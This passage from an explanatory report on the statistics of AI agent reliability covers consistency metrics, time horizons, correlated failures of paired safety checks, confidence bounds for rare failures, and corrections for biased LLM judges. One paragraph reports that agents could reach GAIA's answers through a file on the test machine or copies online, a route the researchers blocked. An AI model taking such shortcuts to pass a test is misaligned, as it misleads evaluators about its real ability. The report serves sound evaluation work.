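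| | Environment | Success when data formats change, relative to normal | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | Success on rephrased requests, relative to normal | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes (an AUC) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
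| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no breach of a constraint | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the breaches | 0.39–0.88 |

The agents attempted tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web research, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, and the researchers then rephrased the requests, made tools fail and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any constraints.

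The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when a request was merely reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Recent models broke fewer constraints, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

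Some of these results depend heavily on the scoring formula. For a task that an agent solves in a share *p* of its runs, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that never solves a task therefore scores 1, while a better one that solves it nine times in ten scores 0.64. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solves 17% of tasks, yet it has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the other fourteen. The formula may account for part of the apparent stagnation, and for part of the finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones.

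The first version of the formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the final paper corrects it. The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file on the test machine or copies online, and they blocked those routes. After both changes, they still found that reliability lagged behind accuracy.

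The high scores for handling faults need similar caution. The test disrupted 20% of tool calls but allowed up to three retries, which succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of the disruptions remained after all three retries, so about 2% of all tool calls ended in an error.

A broader objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but think current agents are far from that. In *New Paper*, their commentary on the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They acknowledge that the trend they measured would reach perfect reliability in about three years if it continued in a straight line, but they doubt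 it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. It is an index rather than a probability, so multiplying it by the number of uses does not give the expected number of failures. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents lack the settled definition of failure, mix of demands and operating conditions that this definition requires. A company with one narrow use can specify all three, and it would learn more from its own failure probability than from the index.

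### Failure over longer tasks

Not every task divides neatly into steps. An alternative is to treat failure as something that can happen at any moment. The hazard rate *h* is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, the probability of finishing a task of *t* minutes is

P(success) = e^(−*ht*)

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model for METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), with *t* as the time a human expert needs for the task. An agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. Under a constant hazard, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) and 99% of the time on tasks 1/69 as long.

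METR's published horizons drop off faster than that. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed the figures for two models from August 2025:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon reported by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, so no single hazard rate describes its performance. It also finds some short tasks hard, so its success rate falls below 80% at shorter task lengths than the constant-hazard model predicts.

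The choice of statistical model matters more as the required reliability rises. METR fits a logistic curve, P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *T*₅₀)ᵇ], where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon and *b* sets the steepness. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *b* of about 0.81. Extending that curve gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, whereas assuming a constant hazard gives two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

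Even the 80% figures are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Both 80% horizons in the table lie in that range, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. The human times are also uncertain. In its enlarged task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. According to ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is much more certain than the individual figures, because the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

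Those tasks have since become too easy for models. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on those that call for judgment.

Work inside companies may differ even more from the tests. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little because they compare extrapolations with results on a different kind of task. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and a horizon is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail at a particular company's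 jobs.

### Checks that fail together

Developers often try to reduce failures by adding a second check, such as another model that reviews the first one's output. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of harmful outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

*q*² + ρ × *q* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the miss rate of each check. With ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 harmful outputs a day, 55 would get through instead of 10.

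A shared blind spot is enough to produce such a correlation. If one harmful output in 19 is written in a code that neither check can read, and each check independently misses a random 5% of the others, then each check misses 10% overall and the pair misses 5.5%. Adding more checks with the same blind spot cannot reduce the combined miss rate below one in 19, or 5.3%.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and each version was run on a million test cases. Most versions failed very rarely, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

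Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Using another company's model as a second check therefore helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

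Agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, according to a 2026 experiment that Pan and colleagues cite. They advise against multiplying the failure rates of components without evidence that the components fail independently. They also note that a reviewing agent adds little if it only reprocesses the first agent's evidence. A check that consults a separate source, such as the payment record itself, is more likely to catch what the first check missed. Running both checks on the same known failures and counting how many both miss would test this directly.

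### How bad the failures are

Because a frequency counts all failures alike, engineers usually multiply by severity:

Risk = P(failure) × average severity of a failure

Rabanser and colleagues compute their safety score as 1 minus this product, with a severity of 0.25 for a low-grade breach, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The product can hide large differences. The agents ranked fifth and sixth on Princeton's dashboard both complied with the constraints on 96% of tasks and both have a safety score of 0.98, but the average severity of a breach was 0.29 for one and 0.55 for the other.

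The scale also understates differences in severity, since it counts an irreversible deletion as only four minor slips. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

Measuring severity in dollars avoids the compressed scale but makes the average hard to estimate. Suppose one failure in 10,000 costs $1 million and the others cost $10 each. The true average is about $110. A tester who collects 1,000 failures has a 90% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones, in which case they would estimate the average at $10.

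Aviation deals with this by setting a separate maximum frequency for each severity level. Catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, while less severe ones may happen more often. The operator of a chatbot that receives a million queries a day could do the same, accepting 100 wrong opening times a day but only one leaked customer record a year. The first target allows a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per query, and the second allows 1 in 365 million.

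## What a limited number of trials can show

Suppose the chatbot's operator runs 10,000 test queries to check whether it meets the target of 1 wrong opening time in 10,000, and finds no errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chatbot with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of making no errors in the test, and one with twice that rate still has a 14% chance.

### No failures in *n* trials

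Under the binomial model, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This makes *np* roughly −ln 0.05, or 2.996, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

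If the test produces failures, the tester finds the *p* at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 5%. The 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

| Trials | No failures, exact | No failures, 3/*n* | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.66% | 6.16% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 0.909% | 1.21% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 0.0474% | 0.0629% |
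| 300,000 | 0.000999% | 0.001% | 0.00158% | 0.00210% |

A model that gives no harmful answer to the 520 AdvBench requests could still fail once in 174 uses. Showing that it fails at most once in 2,000 uses takes 5,990 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in a billion would take about three billion. These figures hold only if the judge recorded every outcome correctly.

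The 95% confidence level describes the method, not any particular model. If a company ran 100 trials on each of 1,000 models that all failed 3% of the time, about 48 would show no failures, and the 2.95% upper bound would be wrong for all 48.

### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

An interval limits the failure rate from below as well as above. The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell-shaped normal curve:

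*p̂* ± 1.96 × √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*]

where *p̂* is the observed failure rate. With no failures the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the system perfect. This happens in practice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, applied the formula to a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. Some of the intervals had no width, and others extended past 0% or 100%.

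In one set of simulated 100-question tests, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The true accuracies were drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, so few were close to either end, where such intervals are less reliable. For a system that fails 1% of the time, 37% of 100-trial tests show no failures, and intervals calculated the same way contain the true rate in only 63% of tests.

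Three other methods avoid this collapse:

| 95% interval | No failures in 100 | One failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0.03% to 5.45% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.18% to 5.45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.24% to 5.39% |

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial formula. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would be below 2.5%. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it in at least 95% of tests. After a test with no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n* because it splits the 5% risk of error between the two ends.

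Wilson's interval keeps the normal curve but works out the margin of error from each candidate rate *p* instead of from *p̂*. It contains every *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

The Wilson interval has only approximately 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues still prefer it to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% but is often wider than necessary. Their preference is reasonable for reporting a model's accuracy, but a safety claim needs the guarantee. After 100 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is 2.63%. A system that fails slightly more often than that has a 6.9% chance of passing all 100 trials, which is higher than the 5% a 95% bound should allow.

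A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible. After *k* failures in *n* trials, it becomes a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Only this method supports the statement most people want to make, that the failure rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, but the statement is reliable only if the prior is. A developer whose prior was equivalent to 900 failure-free trials could run 100 real ones without a failure and report an upper bound of 0.3%, based mostly on the prior.

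### How many trials to run

A test plan has to control false rejection as well as false certification. The plan of 5,990 trials with no failures allowed gives a model that fails slightly more than once in 2,000 uses a 5% chance of passing. But it also rejects 45% of models that fail only once in 10,000, five times better than the target. Allowing a few failures in a longer test reduces this waste:

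| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model failing 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,490 | 75% |
| 2 | 12,590 | 87% |
| 3 | 15,510 | 93% |

Every row has the same 5% risk of falsely certifying a model whose true failure rate is at the target. A developer who is confident that the model is far better than the target can choose the first row, but one whose model is close to the target may need to allow more failures and run more trials than the table shows.

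For comparing two models on the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula with both risks in it:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V* ÷ *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *V* is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for a 20% risk of missing a real one. In Miller's example *V* is 1/9, and detecting a difference of three percentage points requires 969 questions. Many specialised benchmarks have far fewer. The formula uses the normal approximation, so it suits mid-range accuracies but not rare failures.

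### Separate samples of positives and negatives

A detector has two error rates, and a random sample may be large enough to estimate only one of them precisely. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 random cases contain about 990 negatives and ten positives. If the detector makes no mistakes, the upper bound is 0.3% for the false positive rate and 26% for the false negative rate. The Stockholm head scans had the same imbalance. With 3,726 patients without a bleed, the Wilson interval for the best program's false positive rate runs from 0.8% to 1.4%. With 176 bleeds, the interval for its false negative rate runs from 6.1% to 14.9%.

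In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) describe a credit card fraud detector that has to catch at least 98% of frauds. To show this with 95% confidence, a test must include 149 frauds and the detector must catch them all. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample would need about 149,000 transactions. Even then, a detector that misses 1% of frauds, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. Albertini and colleagues calculate their intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test cases. This has the same flaw as the normal approximation. If the detector missed no frauds in the test, it misses none in any of the new samples, so the interval has no width.

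Collecting positives and negatives separately, such as 500 confirmed frauds and 5,000 ordinary transactions, takes less work. Each error rate then has its own sample size and bound, but testers have to recalculate the overall accuracy and the positive predictive value for the base rate in real use. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) describes a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would report 94% accuracy, and a tester with the opposite mix would report 86%. Weighting by the actual numbers of cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. The confirmed frauds must also resemble the frauds that the detector will encounter, and they may not, because a bank's files contain only the frauds that somebody noticed.

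### When test cases resemble one another

Testers often write one harmful request and then produce variations of it. A thousand variations provide less information than a thousand unrelated prompts, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next.

Suppose the prompts come in families of *m*, and the outcomes of two prompts in the same family have a correlation of ρ. If a single outcome has variance σ², the total number of failures among *m* independent prompts has variance *m*σ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the new variance by the old one gives

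Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 100 families of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.5 within families, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182, independent ones, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. For rare failures, this bound is close to the worst case at that correlation. If half of the failures came from families in which every prompt failed and half were isolated, the correlation would still be about 0.5, but the bound would be only about 0.5%.

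Survey statisticians have used the design effect since at least the 1960s. Miller's paper brought a closely related method, clustered standard errors, to language model evaluation. The method uses the test results to estimate how correlated the questions in each group are, and adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

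Clustered standard errors do not work for a test without failures, because when all outcomes are the same, every term in the formula is zero and so is the standard error. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, extend the method to sensitivity and specificity, for example when a test includes several scans of each patient, but they too exclude rates of exactly 0% or 100%. In simulations of small tests with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping achieved the stated coverage at every sample size.

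The correlation must then be estimated from other data, such as earlier tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two benchmarks. It was 0.74 among school maths problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same code repository. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's true score only 54% of the time. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect, using a correlation estimated from other questions, raised this to 93%.

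Qiu warns that the correlation depends on the model as well as the benchmark. These are also correlations between correct answers, and rare harmful answers may cluster differently. A tester with no good estimate of ρ can set it to 1 and count each family as a single trial. The bound for 100 clean families is then 2.95%, and it holds for any correlation within families, as long as the families are independent of each other.

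Running the same question several times creates another kind of family. Miller shows that with *K* runs of each of *n* questions, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Running each question more times reduces the variance that comes from the model answering the same question differently, but not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, running each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

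*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses a mixed model, in which every question has its own difficulty, to estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeated runs. NIST's summary compares two sets of questions on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. The models' results varied more from question to question on word problems about small tables, and more from run to run on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. A tester would gain more from new questions in the first case and from repeated runs in the second. Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

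Official advice for testers is less specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document recommends diverse test items and mentions power analysis (calculating sample size from both risks), but gives no formula for either.

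### Stopping when the results look good

All of these bounds assume that the tester fixed the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a developer plans 5,990 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 9,490 trials, where one failure is acceptable. After a second failure the developer extends it again, and so on down the table of test plans. Each row alone has a 5% risk of certifying a model that fails slightly more than once in 2,000 uses, but the chance that such a model passes at one of the four rows is 11%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary test continuously, with no limit on its length, is certain to get the desired result eventually, even if it is false.

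Anytime-valid methods allow the tester to look after every trial. They treat the test as a series of bets. The developer starts with £1 and bets that the model fails less than once in 2,000 uses, hoping that the true rate is about 1 in 10,000. Each trial multiplies the money by the probability of its outcome at the hoped-for rate, divided by the probability at the target rate:

No failure: 0.9999 ÷ 0.9995 = 1.0004

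Failure: 0.0001 ÷ 0.0005 = 0.2

If the model's failure rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, the average multiplier is 0.9995 × 1.0004 + 0.0005 × 0.2, which equals 1, so the developer has no expected gain. If the rate is higher, the developer loses on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the total ever reaches £20 to 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The developer can stop and certify the model as soon as the total reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of false certification. Statisticians call this running total an e-process. For a risk of α, the threshold is 1/α.

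This freedom requires extra trials. Without failures, the total reaches £20 after 7,488 trials, 25% more than the fixed plan needs. Each failure adds about 4,020 trials but does not end or invalidate the test.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to a harder problem, in which the auditor also uses earlier results to choose each case. Their auditor bets against the claim that a system reaches a minimum accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. In one experiment, the system extracted facts such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditing program had no access to the categories, yet it learned to pick most of its cases from the weak ones. In another experiment, the researchers planted a weakness in a system's answers to chemistry questions. An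 auditor that knew where to look needed about 15 to 25 cases to prove it. When there was no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

An audit of this kind cannot give an average failure rate, because the auditor picks cases that are likely to fail. How convincing a pass is depends on how well the auditor searched. In the chemistry experiment, auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had the planted weakness. A company that wants to know how often its system fails has to draw cases at random from the operating distribution, though it can use the betting method to decide when to stop.

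## When the judge that counts failures makes mistakes

One person would need about two and a half years to read 300,000 test outputs at a minute each, so developers often have a language model decide which outputs are failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that Pinterest uses to estimate how much of what users see breaks the site's rules. It labels more than a million items a day at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. Such judges make mistakes, and ordinary confidence bounds don't account for those mistakes.

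### Two error rates and a biased count

The judge is itself a detector whose positive cases are failures, so its sensitivity is the share of failures it flags and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, adding its correct flags to its wrong ones gives

Apparent failure rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 outputs and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

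0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.0109

The judge reports a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of its flags are wrong. Its misses barely affect the reported rate, because a judge that caught every failure would also report 1.1%. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their judge's instructions mainly to limit false positives.

When failures are common, the bias can go the other way. A judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones gives the correct total if 25% of answers are wrong, because its misses and false alarms cancel out. It overstates lower failure rates and understates higher ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. At all but a few of those rates, the ordinary 95% interval around the raw count almost never contained the true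 rate.

### Undoing the bias

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = [apparent failure rate − (1 − specificity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags acceptable outputs at the same rate as failures. In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 gives the true rate of 0.001.

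That works because the example assumes the judge's error rates are known exactly. A tester who measures specificity on 1,000 acceptable outputs gets a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the failure rate the tester is trying to measure. If the judge flags 7 of the 1,000 outputs instead of the expected 10, the corrected failure rate is 0.44%. If it flags 13, the corrected rate is −0.24%, which is impossible.

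Reducing the standard error of the corrected rate to 0.02 percentage points would take about 310,000 labelled acceptable outputs. People could reach the same standard error without the judge by labelling a random sample of only about 25,000 outputs.

Known negatives are sometimes easy to get. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates how many scientific papers language models wrote. It measures the detector's false positive rate on papers from 2020 to 2022, when ChatGPT was not yet in use and practically every flag was a false alarm. The correction assumes that the detector misses nothing and that human authors still write as they did in 2022.

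Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the judged outputs and the human labels. It rests on this variance:

Variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + θ² × sens(1 − sens) ÷ *m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec) ÷ *m*₀] ÷ J²

Here *p* is the apparent failure rate among *n* judged outputs, and people have labelled *m*₁ outputs as failures and *m*₀ as acceptable. With 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true failure rate in about 95% of the simulations.

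They also worked out when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs, and can label as many as the tester likes. At a failure rate of 50%, the easiest case, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. At 1% it has to be right 99% of the time, and at 0.1%, 99.9%. None of the seven judges they tried met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Votes like these are partly a matter of taste, so even a very capable judge may never predict them well enough. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

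### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. It throws away the most direct evidence in them, which is how many of the labelled outputs were failures. Prediction-powered inference starts from that number:

1. People label a random sample of 500 outputs from the model under test and find that 22% are failures.
2. The judge labels the same 500 outputs and flags 28%.
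3. The judge labels 10,000 other outputs from the same model and flags 26%.
4. The judge flagged more in the small sample than in the large one, so the small sample probably contains too many failures by chance. The tester moves the human figure down by a fraction λ of the gap.

Estimate = 22% + λ × (26% − 28%)

The judge's bias cancels because it affects both of the judge's figures equally. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the variance smallest:

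λ = [*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)] × θ(1 − θ) × J ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *m* is the number of human labels and *n* the number of other outputs the judge has labelled. In practice the tester fills in θ, J and *p* from the data. For a true failure rate of 20% and a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of output, λ is 0.63 and the estimate is 20.7%. The result is about as precise as 1,000 human labels would be alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction, given the same 500 labels, is worth only about 510.

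This method, too, helps little when failures are rare. With the first example's judge and a failure rate of 0.1%, λ falls to 0.08 and the judge reduces the variance by at most 7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as the original method, which is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. They then estimated how often voters on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a tenth of the votes. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the interval around the raw count never contained the true rate for three of the six pairings of judge and rival. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. But a tenth of the votes was only about 45 labels per rival,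 and 45 labels alone give an interval about 25 points wide, so there is no sign that adding the judges made the estimates more precise.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, take a third approach. Their method finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make the observed counts most probable. It considers only error rates inside 75% Bayesian intervals computed from the human labels, so a small sample cannot lead it to implausible error rates. When they estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, the method cut the average squared error by about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more human labels would. Estimating separate error rates for outputs on which the judge was more and less confident cut the error by over 30% when labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias if the true error rates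 lie outside the intervals. When failures are rare, a wrong interval for the false positive rate does the most harm.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

PPI++ needs fresh human labels for every model. Rogan-Gladen can reuse labels from an earlier model, even if the new one fails at a different rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This would save a lot of labelling for a developer who tests a new version every week.

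Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, checked whether they do stay the same. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's. It caught 35% of Gemma's wrong answers and 40% of Qwen's. The estimated failure rates were:

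| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Judge's raw count | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | 75.6% | 42.3% |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | 19.3% | 34.2% |

Gemma was the better model by about 5 points. With borrowed error rates it looked 33 points worse, and the 95% interval of 19 to 49 points did not reveal the error. Using Gemma's own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval for its failure rate then ran from 0% to 100% because J was only 0.09. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gap, with an interval of 6 to 24 points.

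Fiedler also derives the bias that borrowing causes. In terms of failures, it is

Bias = [θ × change in sensitivity + (1 − θ) × change in false positive rate] ÷ J

where the changes run from the old model to the new one and J comes from the old one. For Gemma this gives 46 points of the 52-point error. For rare failures, the second term is almost all that counts. If the judge's false positive rate is 1% on the old model and 1.5% on the new one, a new model that fails 0.1% of the time will appear to fail 0.66% of the time.

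PPI++ does not solve this problem. Fiedler shows that with another model's labels it is unbiased only if λ equals 1 ÷ J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula. He advises comparing J between the models before sharing labels, but treats a small difference as only a minimum requirement. On maths questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet borrowed error rates made Gemma look clearly worse than Qwen when the two were almost equal.

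*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) had more success, using quality scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. It fitted a conversion from a cheap judge's scores to GPT-5's scores, using answers from one Llama model. The conversion was also right on average for that model with a new random seed or a different system prompt, and for a larger Llama model. For a model told to give unhelpful answers, it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code. The main experiment treated GPT-5's scores as correct, so it could not detect any errors GPT-5 shared with the cheap judge, which is also an OpenAI model.

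The paper recommends collecting 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new model to check that the conversion still holds. That number is reasonable for average quality but far too small for rare failures. With 200 acceptable outputs, the standard error of a 1% false positive rate is 0.7 percentage points, so a rise to 1.5% would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

### When the human labels are wrong

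All these methods assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time and people mistakenly mark 0.5% of its acceptable outputs as failures. A perfect judge would appear to miss five failures in six, because most of the outputs that people labeled as failures were acceptable.

A reference label can also cover fewer kinds of error than the judge does. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) scored judges on whether an answer repeated a particular false claim, and counted a false alarm when a judge flagged an answer that avoided the claim. Human reviewers checked 25 of these cases. In 22 the judge had found a different, real error, in two the reference label was wrong, and one was unclear. A tester who put these "false alarms" into the Rogan-Gladen formula would subtract real failures from the count.

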